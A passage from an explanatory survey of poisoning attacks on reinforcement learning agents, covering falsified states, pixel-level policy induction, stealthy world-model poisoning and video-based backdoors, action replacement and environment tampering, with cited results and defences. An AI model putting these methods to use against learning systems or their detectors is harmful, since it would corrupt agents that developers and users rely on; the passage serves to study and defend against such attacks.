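Suppose the attacker now alters the state signal on its way to the van, showing L whenever the van is at R, so the van only ever observes L. Travelling and idling both give a reward of 0 and seem to leave it at L, so serving looks best. A Q-learning van that settles on serving gets 10 per episode, compared with 18 for the clean policy. But if the van travels while exploring, it still arrives at R, and serving there gives a reward of 2 even though the van observes L.

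An attacker who changed the environment so that travelling always failed would produce the same reported states but different rewards. This is what happens when the van travels from L and then serves:

| | No attack | R shown as L | Travelling really fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the van is | R | R | L |
| Where it is told it is | R | L | L |
| Reward for serving | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The stray rewards of 2 are evidence of the false report, and some learners can use them. A policy-gradient method, for example, can score an action by all the reward that actually follows it. With only one visible state, it cannot learn when to travel, but travelling at random on about one step in ten raises the value of an episode from 10 to about 11.9. An attacker who wants the false states to look consistent must also falsify some rewards.

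Behzadan and Munir similarly distinguish between the environment and the sensors. An attacker might rearrange obstacles on the road around a self-driving car, which changes the world, or blind the car's cameras with a laser, which changes only the car's observations.

### Scrambled labels

False states sometimes hurt the agent only after the attack ends. If the attacker swaps the labels L and R throughout training, the van learns to travel when shown R and serve when shown L, and it earns the full 18. Once the labels are correct again, the van serves at L, never leaves, and earns 10.

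*Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) proposes an attack that swaps state labels at random, because an agent that knew how they were swapped could reverse the change. Before training, the attacker picks a permutation of the state labels, with every permutation equally likely, and applies it throughout. Ten states allow about 3.6 million permutations. The attacker does not need to know the transition probabilities, and the learner sees a consistent environment that may or may not be the real one.

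With two places, the attacker's choice amounts to a coin toss. Suppose the van knows this but has no other information about which place pays more. Staying to serve at L is worth 10 in one possible world and 20 in the other, an average of 15. Moving to R is worth 18 and 9 in the same two worlds, respectively, an average of 13.5, so the van should stay. If it knew the truth, it would move in the first world and stay in the second, for an average of 19, which is 4 more than it gets by always staying.

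Lu and colleagues prove a general lower bound on this kind of loss. The victim's expected regret is at least ε × Pₑ, where Pₑ is the probability that the best possible guess about the true world is wrong, and ε is a minimum loss from using any policy other than the best one for that world. They call the attack "invincible" because the bound holds even if the victim knows the attacker's strategy. The bound assumes that each possible world has a different best policy, and that the victim settles on a policy using only what it saw in training. A van that kept exploring with correct labels could still discover that R gives a reward of 2.

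### Inducing a policy through pixels

The early experiments falsified states in video games, where the state is an image that the attacker can change slightly. In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) attacked a deep Q-network (DQN), a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network and had learned to play Atari games from screen images. Their attacker could alter the pixels but not the score. The attacker knew the victim's reward function and the type of input, but not the network's exact design or weights.

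The attacker first trained its own agent on the reversed score to produce a policy for losing. It also trained a replica of the victim on the same observations. For each new frame, it used the replica to find a small change to the pixels that made the replica choose the losing policy's action, then passed the altered frame to the victim. The victim also used the altered frame as the next state in its updates, which corrupted what its network learned.

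The attack depends on changes designed for one network also working on another. In a test on Pong, more than 70 per cent of them did. In the main experiment, the victim's reward soon fell below that of an agent trained without interference, and the victim kept losing. But the experimenters were still showing it false frames when they recorded these rewards, so the result does not show how much of the damage came from a bad policy and how much from the false frames misleading the agent as it played.

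In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) altered each frame with a fixed probability once the DQN was close to its best performance. The attacker could see the network's weights. On Breakout and Pong, agents that received false frames 20 or 40 per cent of the time got worse and then recovered. At 80 and 100 per cent, they did not recover before the experiment ended.

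When the agents then played on clean frames, those from the 80 and 100 per cent groups still played badly, so their policies had changed. Those that had recovered played almost as well as an agent that had never been attacked, and they coped better with altered frames at test time. Behzadan and Munir suggest that recovery begins once the experience memory holds enough altered frames for the network to learn from them.

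Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, had already seen false frames strengthen an agent. The 2018 survey by Behzadan and Munir lists this work as a training-time attack, but Kos and Song attacked a Pong agent that had finished training. Altering every tenth frame did little, while altering a similar number of frames when the agent expected to score was very effective.

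In that work, Kos and Song trained an agent on false frames only as a defence. They retrained it on altered frames until it played well again, and it then withstood some alterations larger and smaller than those it had practised on. They describe these results, which come from one game and one learning algorithm, as preliminary. Still, the results fit the recoveries in the DQN experiments. The rewards in both cases were true, so an agent could learn the right response to an altered frame as long as the frame still showed roughly where the ball was.

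### Why the method fails on agents that act partly at random

Except when exploring, DQN always takes the action with the highest estimated value. An attacker only has to make the estimate for its target action slightly higher than the others to be almost sure the agent will take it. Policy-gradient methods usually learn a stochastic policy, which gives each action a probability. Sun and colleagues point out that if an altered state raises the target action's probability to 0.51, the agent still does something else 49 per cent of the time.

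They adapted the 2017 method to policy-gradient agents on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. The target policy was always to go right. In most cases the method failed to make the agent choose that action, even when it was allowed much larger changes than their own attack. The test altered the states using a different procedure from the one in the main Pong experiment, so it was not an exact repeat.

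Their own attack succeeded on both tasks. The attacker works on a whole batch of experience at a time, predicts what policy the learner will have after training on the altered batch, and picks the alteration that brings this policy closest to the target. The attack therefore depends on how the agent learns from the states, whereas the older method mainly tries to control how the agent responds to the next state.

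### Falsifying the next state without knowing the environment

Li, Zhang and Wu (2024) combine false states with false rewards in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*. Their attacker sits between the environment and an online learner and can rewrite the reward and the next state in each record. The attacker does not know the transition probabilities or the learner's algorithm.

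It does need to know the reachable set for each state and action, meaning every state that could possibly come next. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker can learn this by watching the agent. With probability δ, the attacker replaces the true next state with one drawn at random from the reachable set, each member being equally likely. The learner then sees these transition probabilities:

false P(s′ | s, a) = (1 − δ) · P(s′ | s, a) + δ / (number of reachable states)

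Each reported state is possible, which makes the attack harder to notice but also weaker. In the two-place world every action has only one possible result, so this attacker could not falsify any next state. If travelling from L succeeded 90 per cent of the time, the attacker could make it appear to succeed as little as half the time, but no less. That would lower the apparent value of trying to travel until it works from about 17.8 to 16.4, still far above the 10 for staying at L, so the attacker would have to change the rewards too.

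The attacker tries to make the learner adopt a target policy with as little disturbance as possible. It minimises the sum of the squared reward changes plus a weighted sum of the squared δ values, under the same margin constraint on Q-values as in the offline reward attack of Ma and colleagues. Since these Q-values depend on unknown transition probabilities, the attacker starts with a guess and adjusts the false rewards and δ values after each batch of the learner's experience.

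The test was a small maze in which each attempted move failed 70 per cent of the time. Without interference, a Q-learning agent would go right from the starting square. The attacker wanted it to go down instead, through squares that carried a penalty. Over five runs the agent learned to go down, and the Q-value for doing so led by 1.0, the margin the attacker had set. The attacker did this partly by raising the reward for going down and penalising a move to the right. When the use of false states was penalised more heavily, the attacker used fewer of them and changed the rewards more.

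This is limited evidence that the attack works in unknown environments. The maze produced a new record for every state and action at each iteration, so the attacker never had to wait for the agent to explore. Li and colleagues also leave open whether the method always converges.

They call their attack "environment poisoning" but state that the attacker does not alter the environment's transition probabilities. Under the definitions used here, the attack combines state and reward poisoning.

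### Poisoning a learned model of the world

Some agents use their records to train a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. They plan by trying out actions in this model before they act. If a recorded next state is false, the model learns false dynamics, and every plan that relies on them may suffer.

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) presents SWAAP, a method for poisoning the data used to update a world model. In the paper's scenario, a developer has trained a world model on a million clean records and then updates it with 5,000 new ones. The attacker can change the recorded next state in at most 500 of the new records, but not the current states, actions or rewards. In the main experiments, the attacker knows the model's design and weights and has access to a clean copy of the environment.

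In SWAAP, the attacker first searches for a world model that stays close to the true dynamics but leads the agent to plan badly. The attacker then selects the 10 per cent of records that fit this harmful model worst and alters their next states, so that ordinary training on the data pushes the victim's model towards the harmful one. A further term in the calculation keeps each change about as large as the clean model's usual prediction error.

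The main victim, TD-MPC2, compares 512 possible three-step action sequences, carries out the first action of the best one, and then plans again. The table gives its average return on five of the twelve tasks. "Random changes" is a comparison attack that alters records but isn't designed to produce a harmful model.

| Task | Clean | Random changes | SWAAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | 868 | 826 | 775 |
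| Dog running | 637 | 607 | 478 |
| Cheetah running | 838 | 830 | 806 |
| Robot arm, soccer | 1,724 | 1,711 | 1,479 |
| Robot arm, pushing | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 |

SWAAP reduced the return on all twelve tasks, by 4 to 25 per cent, and did more damage than random changes on ten of them. These figures come from settings that favour stealth, and the attacker could do more harm by making larger changes. Replacing the victim's model outright with the harmful one was far more destructive on some tasks, cutting the humanoid's return to 307, but that requires direct access to the model.

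The altered data looked almost normal. For the walking humanoid, the average gap between the recorded next states and the clean model's predictions was 9.0 per cent before and after the attack. This is a weak test, because the average includes the 90 per cent of records that the attacker left alone. Hu and colleagues also tried a detector that adds up prediction errors along each sequence of records. On the pushing task, it caught 40 per cent of cases when the attacker put little weight on stealth, with false alarms on 6 per cent of clean data. At the main setting, it caught 8 per cent and was barely better than chance.

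A defence called TRIM, which discards the records with the largest prediction errors during training, made matters worse on the humanoid task. Hu and colleagues suspect that it threw away clean records and kept poisoned ones. Checking the model's predictions after deployment looks more promising, because the prediction error on the pushing task rose from 0.080 to 0.171. By then, however, the agent may already have acted on bad plans. None of the defences was designed for this attack, so a defender who knew about it might do better.

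In the basic attack, the altered next state may not match the state at the start of the following record, and a simple consistency check could detect the mismatch. Hu and colleagues therefore tested a version that changes the state in both records. With 5 per cent of the states altered, the humanoid's return still fell to 784, so such a check would not stop the attack. Adding more clean records to the update weakened the attack but did not eliminate it.

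The experiments mostly alter the compressed internal descriptions that the model computes from its observations. In practice, someone tampering with a robot's raw recordings would have to find observations that produce those altered descriptions. A preliminary test, in which the attacker altered raw observations without knowing the victim's exact weights, suggests that this may be possible.

An attacker can also exploit a world model without changing what it has learned. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) considers a supplier of robot videos who makes barely visible changes to the frames. The videos show safe behaviour, and a robot trained directly on them would learn to behave safely. But if a developer feeds them into an existing world model to generate more training data, the model can produce dangerous demonstrations or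 false outcomes, which Rathbun and colleagues use to plant a backdoor. Models that generate video from written instructions were easier to manipulate when the instructions were vague or the scene was slightly unfamiliar. A developer who writes precise instructions removes only the first weakness, because the supplier chooses the scene.

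## What happens when the agent's actions are changed?

An attacker can also replace the agent's action after the agent has chosen it. The environment responds to the replacement, but the agent credits the result to the action it chose. Sun and colleagues give the example of someone adding a little force to a self-driving car's steering wheel. The agent steers 90 degrees to the left but the wheel turns 100, so the agent learns a biased way of steering.

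Suppose the van at L chooses to travel and the attacker makes it idle instead. The van stays at L and earns 0, so it learns that travelling achieves nothing. Unlike the victim of a false state or reward, it observes its true state and reward. It is wrong only about which action produced them.

This attacker has less freedom than the others because it cannot set a reward or a state directly. The agent can only observe outcomes that one of its available actions could have produced in that state. At L, the attacker cannot produce a reward of 2 or −8, or a "serve" that gives a reward of 1 and also moves the van to R. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an attacker who changes the transition probabilities is strictly more powerful, because changing them is like replacing the agent's action with one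 that isn't on its list.

### Swapping two actions

The main theory comes from Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent learns online over K episodes of H steps each (T = KH steps in total), and the attacker wants it to learn a target policy. They measure an attack by its cost, which is the number of actions the attacker replaces, and its loss, which is the number of steps at which the agent's own choice differs from the target policy.

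The obvious method is the exchange attack, in which the attacker swaps the best action and the target action whenever the agent picks either one. The target policy then looks optimal, so a no-regret learner adopts it and the loss grows more slowly than T. But the attacker has to intervene every time the agent picks a target action that differs from the best one, and a successful attack makes the agent pick the target action almost always. The number of interventions can therefore grow in proportion to T.

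In the two-place world, with "serve everywhere" as the target, the attacker swaps "serve" and "travel" at L. The van learns to choose "serve" there, but the swap sends it to R, where it earns its usual 2 per step. The attacker has to replace one action in every episode, and the van still collects the full 18. Liu and Lai count this lack of harm as a second drawback. The van would be harmed later if the attacker stopped swapping actions and the van actually served at L.

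### Making the alternatives worse

As in sublinear reward attacks, the attacker limits the total amount of tampering by leaving the target action alone and making every other action look worse. In Liu and Lai's α-portion attack, the attacker intervenes only when the agent picks a non-target action, replacing it with the worst available action with probability α and with the target action otherwise. The worst action is the one with the lowest Q-value if the agent follows the target policy afterwards.

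At L, serving forever is worth 10. Idling once and then serving is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, while travelling and then serving at R is worth 18, so idling is the worst action. With α = 1, the attacker turns every "travel" into "idle", so travelling appears to be worth 9. The table shows what happens at L under both attacks and the Q-value each choice appears to have.

| The van chooses | No attack | Exchange attack | α-portion attack, α = 1 |
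|---|---|---|---|
| serve | serves, 17.2 | travels, 18 | serves, 10 |
| travel | travels, 18 | serves, 17.2 | idles, 9 |
| idle | idles, 16.2 | idles, 16.2 | idles, 9 |

Serving is now worth 1 more than idling. Liu and Lai's episodes have a fixed length and no discounting, so the two-place world is only a discounted analogue of their setting. The gap would be the same in a fixed-length episode, because a van that idles once misses exactly one serving.

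The proof that the target policy looks optimal works backwards from the end of an episode. At the last step, only the immediate reward counts, and any action other than the target action yields a mixture of the target action's reward and a lower one. If the target policy is best from step h + 1 onwards, the same comparison shows that it is best at step h.

Let Δ be the smallest gap, over all states and steps, between the target action and the worst action. The bound on the cost works as it did for sublinear reward attacks, except that each departure from the target policy now loses the agent at least αΔ on average. If the learner's regret is at most R(T), then

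expected cost ≤ expected loss ≤ R(T) / (αΔ)

The attacker intervenes only when the agent departs from the target, so there can't be more interventions than departures. In the two-place world Δ is 1, so with α = 1 a van whose regret stays below 1,000 departs from the target fewer than 1,000 times on average, however long it trains. With α = 0.1, travelling appears to be worth 9.9, and the limit on departures rises to 10,000.

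### Policies the attacker cannot teach

The α-portion attack needs an action worse than the target action in every state and at every step. Liu and Lai write this condition as

V†(s) > min Q†(s, a)

where V† and Q† are values under the target policy and the minimum is over all actions a.

If the van could not idle, the condition would fail at L. The only actions there would be serving, worth 10, and travelling, worth 18, so the target action would be the worst one available. The attacker could replace "travel" with "serve", but the two choices would then have identical results, so the van would have no reason to prefer "serve". The attacker would have to intervene each time the van picked "travel". To break the tie, the attacker could sometimes send the van to R when it chose "serve", but would have to keep doing so as long as the van kept choosing "serve".

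With idling restored, the two-place world has nine deterministic policies. Three meet the condition: the van's best policy, worth 18 from L, and "serve everywhere" and "serve at L and travel from R", each worth 10 from L. A policy that earns nothing from L cannot qualify, because none of the van's actions has a negative reward and so the attacker cannot make any alternative look worse than 0. An attacker who could falsify rewards without limit could do so.

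Rangi and colleagues prove that in some environments, an attacker who replaces only non-target actions cannot make some target policies optimal, whatever replacements the attacker chooses. They overcome this limit by letting the attacker falsify rewards as well.

### Finding the worst action by trial

An attacker who doesn't know the environment cannot calculate which action is worst. In Liu and Lai's black-box attack, LCB-H, the attacker estimates the worst action from the states, actions and rewards that pass between the agent and the environment.

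The attacker needs to know the value of each action if the agent follows the target policy afterwards, but the agent often does something else. The attacker therefore uses importance sampling, counting later rewards only from episodes in which the environment received the target action at every later step. It gives those episodes extra weight to compensate for the excluded ones. If the attacker sent the target action only half the time when the agent departed from the target policy, the weight could double at each step and reach 2⁹ = 512 in a ten-step episode, so a few episodes would dominate the estimate. LCB-H sets α to 1/H, which keeps the weight below about 2.72 for any episode length.

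When the agent departs from the target action, the attacker usually substitutes the target action. The rest of the time, it substitutes the action with the lowest lower confidence bound, which is the estimated value minus a margin that shrinks as the attacker gathers data. This bound starts at minus infinity for every action, so the attacker tries untested actions first. Many learners do the opposite when they explore and choose the action with the highest upper bound.

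The attacker pays for its ignorance in two ways. Because α is only 1/H, the part of the cost bound that depends on regret is H times larger than with α = 1. Searching for the worst action adds a further term:

307 · S · A · H⁴ · log(2SAT/p) / Δ²

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and the result holds with probability at least 1 − 4p. This term grows only with the logarithm of T.

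The theorem also requires the victim to have low dynamic regret, which compares it with the best policy for each episode instead of a single best policy for the whole run. This is necessary because the environment appears to change from one episode to the next as the attacker tries different replacements. Liu and Lai prove a separate result for UCB-H, a version of Q-learning that adds a bonus to the estimates of rarely tried actions. UCB-H was not designed for changing environments, yet the attacker can still make it follow the target policy almost always while changing a number of actions that grows only logarithmically with T. The bound on this number also grows with the tenth power of H, so it is too loose to be of much use for long episodes.

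The experiments tested LCB-H on UCB-H and two similar learners, in a ring of ten states with five actions. Each run had a billion ten-step episodes. The target policy was random, except that it never used the worst action. The attack's cost and loss grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, and LCB-H did almost as well as an α-portion attack with full knowledge and the same α. The results were similar in a small grid, where the attacker wanted the agent to reach the exit without using a rewarding shortcut.

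The logarithmic growth in these tests is more informative than the theorem's numerical bound. Mean rewards in the ring ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, so Δ was at most 0.6. Even at that value, the bound's search term is more than 12 billion replacements, while the whole run had only 10 billion steps.

### Steering wheels and other continuous actions

These attacks assume that the agent chooses from a short list of actions. A steering angle, however, can take infinitely many values, so an agent would almost never choose exactly the target action. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker accept any action within a fixed distance of the target. If the agent chooses an action outside that range, the attacker substitutes the worst action it has found so far. The attacker searches for this action by dividing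 the range of actions in two, trying one action from each part, and further dividing the parts that look worst.

The same feasibility condition applies here: the best policy within the accepted range must not be the worst overall. The search takes more effort, however, because the effort grows as a power of the number of episodes instead of logarithmically. With the settings in the two main experiments, the exponents are one third and one half, so the total effort still grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

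In one experiment, the agent moved a slider along a rail, and the accepted range covered about 6 per cent of the possible actions. Two deep learning algorithms, DDPG and PPO, ended up choosing an accepted action in more than 98 per cent of the test states. In a second experiment, the agent drove a vehicle across a flat plane. The algorithm TD3 also exceeded 98 per cent there, but DDPG reached only 73 per cent after 700,000 steps and 71 per cent after 800,000.

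The attacker's ignorance of the environment explains only part of DDPG's lower score, since an attacker with full knowledge still got only 84 and then 77 per cent. Luo and colleagues attribute such differences to how well each algorithm copes with a changing environment, so a weaker learner may also be harder to steer. The test states came from the target policy, so these percentages do not show how the agents would behave in other states.

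### Several learners at once

When several agents learn together, the reward of each depends on what all of them do. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) studies an attacker who wants every agent to follow a target policy. The attacker has to make the target a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by changing its own policy alone. The target must also be the only equilibrium, or the agents might settle on another.

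Replacing agents' actions is sometimes not enough to make them learn what the attacker wants. In the simplest example, two agents each choose once between cooperating and defecting. Each receives 1 if both cooperate, 0.5 if only one defects, and 0.1 if both defect. The attacker wants both to defect, which is the worst outcome for each agent. Whatever actions the attacker substitutes when the agents choose another combination, each still receives at least 0.1, so defecting cannot earn them more than the alternatives. The attacker could raise the reward for defecting by sometimes replacing that action too, but would have to keep doing so throughout training.

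The attack becomes possible if, in every state and at every step, some combination of actions is worse for every agent than the target combination. The attacker does nothing when all agents follow the target. Otherwise it replaces their actions with either the target combination or the worse one, and it is more likely to choose the target combination when more agents follow the target. With two agents, it chooses the target combination with probability 1/2 if neither follows the target and 3/4 if one does. Each agent therefore has a reason to switch to the target action, whatever the other does.

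This condition is harder to meet than the one for a single agent. It cannot hold when one agent's gain is always the other's loss, because no outcome is then worse for both. Even when it holds, Liu and Lai need a further assumption about the sizes of the gaps to bound the amount of tampering, and their bound grows with the cube of the number of agents.

The attack was tested in a game with two agents, three states and two steps. When the target was to defect everywhere, the attack's cost and loss both grew in proportion to the length of training. The attacker did much better when the target was to cooperate in two states and defect in the third, where mutual defection gave a reward of 0.9, because both totals then grew sublinearly.

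### Relabelling stored actions

An attacker who can edit a learner's stored experience could let the agent act freely and change the recorded actions afterwards. Sun and colleagues argue that this is equivalent to replacing actions as they happen. Suppose the van idles at L, and the attacker relabels the stored action as "travel". The record shows that the van travelled from L, earned 0 and was still at L. The record would be the same if the van had chosen to travel and the attacker had made it idle.

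The argument applies to a single step of online learning, provided that the agent gives every action some probability. If the van never chose to travel, an attacker who replaces actions could not create a record labelled "travel", but one who relabels them could.

Even when the agent has some chance of choosing every action, the two attacks can produce very different numbers of false records. Suppose that in 100 visits to L, the van chooses to travel 90 times, to serve five times and to idle five times. An attacker who replaces actions can create 90 records of failed journeys, while one who relabels them has only the five idle records to present as failed journeys that earned nothing. After relabelling, the 90 real journeys to R also remain in the data, and they may make whichever action they are assigned to look attractive.

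The equivalence matters less for a fixed dataset, because the recorded actions have already happened and the attacker can only relabel them. Suppose an offline learner has 100 records of each state-action pair in the two-place world. If the attacker swaps the labels "travel" and "idle" in all the records from L, the data match those from the earlier attack on recorded next states, and the van again learns to idle at L. It would also learn this if the attacker relabelled just 51 journeys as "idle" and 50 idles as "travel".

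An online attacker who replaces actions cannot make the agent learn this policy by changing only a sublinear number of actions, because idling is the worst action at L. An offline attacker can, because the dataset is fixed and there are no future steps at which the attacker must keep replacing actions. Liu and Lai's feasibility condition therefore does not protect an offline learner from relabelling.

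Relabelling is also harder to detect offline. Sun and colleagues excluded this attack because an online learner knows which actions it chose and can easily spot a change. An offline learner usually did not choose the recorded actions, so it would need a separate, trustworthy log to compare them with.

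## What happens when the environment itself is changed?

In environment poisoning, everything the agent observes is true. Suppose an attacker blocks the road out of L during training, so that travelling usually fails. When it fails, the van really has tried to travel, is still at L, and gets a reward of 0. An auditor who compared the training records with what happened would find no discrepancy. The van learns to act well in the world it trained in, which causes harm when the road reopens and the van still acts as if it were blocked.

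How often must travelling fail? If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a van at L that keeps trying until it reaches R, and then serves there, can expect a total of

18p / (0.1 + 0.9p)

This is 18 when p is 1. It falls to 10, the value of serving at L forever, when p is 1/9. If travelling succeeds less often than that, "serve" becomes the best action at L.

An auditor could still detect the attack by comparing the training environment with a trusted one, for example by timing a few journeys on the real road. But this requires independent knowledge of how the environment should behave, and developers often use reinforcement learning because they lack a good model of it.

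### A changed reward and a changed report of it

An attacker can change the environment's reward function as well as its transitions. Suppose the attacker wants serving at L to yield 1.81, enough to keep the van there. The attacker could intercept the reward signal and replace 1 with 1.81, or secretly subsidise the customers at L so that each serving actually brings in 1.81.

The thresholds for reward poisoning apply to both the altered signal and the subsidy. An auditor who counts the money in the till can detect the altered signal, because the till holds only 1 per serving, but not the subsidy. The subsidy also costs the attacker 0.81 per step in real money.

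The two methods need different kinds of access too. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Transferable Environment Poisoning* that some rewards arise inside the agent. The reward for eating breakfast depends on how hungry the eater is, and a robot's reward may depend on built-in sensors that its clients cannot reach. An attacker outside such an agent may be able to change only how the world responds to its actions.

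### Finding the cheapest poisoned world

The main theory comes from Rakhsha and colleagues, who studied changes to rewards and transitions separately before combining them in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2021). Their attacker knows the true environment and looks for the smallest change to it that makes the target policy score higher than every other policy by a margin ε. A policy's score is its average reward per step, or a discounted equivalent.

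The attacker pays for each state-action pair it alters:

cost(s, a) = Cᵣ · |change in R(s, a)| + Cₚ · Σ |change in P(s′ | s, a)|

The sum runs over all next states s′, and Cᵣ and Cₚ are the weights on changes to rewards and transitions. The total may be the sum of these costs, the largest of them or something in between. The attacker also cannot make any possible transition impossible, because each probability must stay above a small fixed fraction of its original value.

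Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only has to check the target policy's "neighbours", the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. In this example, with nine states and two actions in each, the target has nine neighbours out of 511 rivals. Checking every rival would take too long, because their number roughly doubles with each extra state.

If the target beats all its neighbours by at least ε, it also beats any rival that differs from it in several states by at least ε. Beating its neighbours makes the target the best policy in the altered world, so the rival can always be improved by switching to the target's action in some state where the two differ. Repeating this one state at a time never lowers the score, and the last policy before the target is one of its neighbours. That neighbour scores at least as well as the original rival and trails the target by at least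 ε, so the rival does too.

The lead in score over a neighbour equals the gap between the two actions' Q-values in the state where the policies differ, multiplied by the share of time the neighbour spends in that state. If the neighbour is rarely there, the attacker needs a wider gap to get the same lead.

### What the attack costs

This relation determines how far each rival action's Q-value must fall, and χ denotes the largest of these required decreases. Rakhsha and colleagues show that, if an attacker changes only rewards in the average-reward setting, the smallest possible value of the largest reward change lies between αχ/2 and χ.

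The factor α measures how much the possible results of different actions overlap. It is the total probability shared by the two state-action pairs whose next-state probabilities differ most. When α is small, the agent's next state depends heavily on its action, so a small reward change in the right place can affect the agent's return repeatedly. That is why raising the reward for serving at L by 0.8 closes a gap of 8. In the four-state chain used in the experiments, α is 0.1, so the upper bound is 20 times the lower one.

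When the attacker can also change transitions, the attack's cost depends on how much the states differ in value under the target policy. The attacker makes an action worse by redirecting it from a good state to the worst one, which achieves little if all states have similar values. Under the target policy "serve everywhere", R has a value of 20 and L has a value of 10. Moving a probability m from R to L therefore lowers the value of travelling by 0.9 × 10 × m = 9m, at a cost of 2mCₚ.

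The 2021 paper's experiments set Cᵣ to 3 and Cₚ to 1. With those weights, making travel from L fail eight times in nine has an attack cost of about 1.8, while a penalty of 8 on travelling has an attack cost of 24. This comparison depends entirely on the weights, which the researchers chose, so it doesn't show that blocking roads is easier than falsifying rewards.

Changing transitions has limits that unrestricted reward changes do not. No change to the transitions can make "idle everywhere" the best policy for the van, because idling always gives a reward of 0 and serving always gives at least 1. Even when an attacker can make a target policy the best one, they may not be able to make it best by the margin they want. Travelling from L is still worth 9 even if it always fails, so an attacker who alters only travelling cannot make serving at L better than travelling by more than 1.

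Rakhsha and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the attack to succeed. Roughly, the target action must be better than taking the rival action and then landing in the worst state, by enough to cover the margin. The attacker then redirects the rival actions towards that state.

### Planners and online learners

A planning agent receives a complete model of the environment, so an attacker only has to alter that model once. The largest change is then a natural measure of the attack's size, since it determines how odd the model looks. An attacker who targets an online learner has to keep the environment altered while the agent trains, so the changes add up over time.

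The best attack depends on which of these two measures is used. The table shows three ways to make the van serve at L by changing only the transitions. "Size" is the probability of the altered outcome.

| Change | Size (just over) | Attacker's work once the van stays at L |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling from L fails | 8/9 | none |
| Travelling from L fails, and serving at R sends the van back to L | 4/9 each | none |
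| Both of these, and serving at L sometimes takes the van to R | 2/9 each | continues |

Someone attacking a planner would choose the last row, where no single probability changes by much more than 0.22.

When the victim learns online, Rakhsha and colleagues forbid any change to the target policy's actions, as in the sublinear reward attacks. Under that rule, only the change in the first row is still allowed, because the target policy also serves at R. Their theory assumes that every policy keeps visiting every state, so R cannot be ignored as it can in the two-place world.

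The rule also makes the attack easier to compute. In general, changing the transitions changes how often each policy visits each state, which makes the attacker's optimization problem non-convex. If the target actions keep their true results, the attacker can calculate in advance what the target policy is worth and how long it takes to get from one state to another. The problem then becomes convex and splits into a separate small problem for each rival action. For a chain of 100 states, the restricted attack took 1.3 seconds to compute and the unrestricted one took 273 seconds.

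Again as in the sublinear reward attacks, a no-regret learner then departs from the target less and less often, and the attacker's average cost shrinks towards zero. For the average-reward case, the expected share of steps on which the learner departs from the target is at most

μ · (expected regret + 2V) / (εT)

where μ is the largest share of time that any neighbour spends in the state where it differs from the target, V is the largest absolute value of any state under the target policy, and T is the number of steps.

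### The experiments with UCRL and Q-learning

Rakhsha and colleagues tested the attacks on the four-state chain and on a nine-state navigation task. In the chain, the agent could move left or right. A move succeeded 90 per cent of the time and otherwise put the agent in a random state. The attacker wanted the agent to always move right.

Against a planner, an attack that changed both rewards and transitions could require much smaller changes than an attack on either alone. Larger margins required larger changes, and in the chain environment an attacker who changed only transitions could not achieve a margin above 0.75.

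The online attacks targeted UCRL, a no-regret algorithm for average reward, and a Q-learning agent with a small, constant exploration rate. In both tasks, the restricted attack made the learner follow the target policy at low cost. The unrestricted attack cost less against a planner, but its total cost against the online learners grew in proportion to time. Departures from the target policy and the attacker's average cost kept falling with UCRL but levelled off with Q-learning, because that agent never stopped exploring and the attacker had to respond each time it explored.

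These are small tasks, and the attacker knew every reward and transition probability in advance. The paper also notes that its experiments don't show which learning algorithms are most vulnerable.

### Terrain and wind

An attacker can rarely set each transition probability separately. More realistically, the attacker controls a few physical settings, such as the friction of a surface, which affect many transitions at once. Xu and colleagues study a robot crossing a grid of hilly terrain, where the chance of moving from one cell to the next depends on the cells' relative heights. The attacker reshapes the terrain at intervals while the robot learns.

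The attacker is itself a reinforcement learning agent. It observes the victim's current policy, adjusts the terrain's heights, lets the victim train for a while, and repeats. It is trained to minimize a combination of how far the victim's behaviour is from the target and how far the altered terrain's effects are from those of the original.

In the main test, the victim learned the attacker's chosen action in 95 per cent of the target states. Two versions of Zhang and colleagues' adaptive reward attack reached 85 and 40 per cent. Some of the terrain changes were large. In a second grid with two goals, the attacker raised by 0.793 the probability that one move would leave the robot where it was.

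The attacks also worked when the attacker practised on one learning algorithm and the victim used another. Every combination succeeded in more than 80 per cent of the target states within 3,000 steps. Xu and colleagues explain that the environment determines which policy is best, while the algorithm affects only how quickly the agent finds it. Practising on Q-learning worked better than practising on a Monte Carlo method, which learns from completed episodes. They think this is partly because their Q-learning agent explored more, so the attacker saw more of what a victim might do.

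That attacker still knew how height affected movement. The attacker in *Spiking Pitch Black* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2022) knows neither the learner nor the environment's equations, but it can change some physical settings and watch the learner's states and actions. A neural network compresses these observations into a short numerical summary of how the learner behaves and how the environment responds.

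In a lunar-landing game, the attacker adjusted the wind every 80 episodes to make the spacecraft hover near the right-hand flag for at least 1,000 steps instead of landing. A DQN agent was following the attacker's desired path after two adjustments, and an agent using PPO, a policy-gradient method, after three. A simpler policy-gradient agent needed about ten. The DQN and PPO agents still hovered when they returned to the game's natural conditions, so the attacker had changed their policies and not just blown the spacecraft off course.

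The attack was scored by how closely a numerical summary of the actual path matched that of the desired path. The attacker's own network produces those summaries, so the scores are less independent than a direct count of successful landings would be. The attacker also needs somewhere to train the attack. In the hilly grid, training took about 23 hours of computing, while carrying out the attack took only 30 seconds.

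### Recovering in the real world

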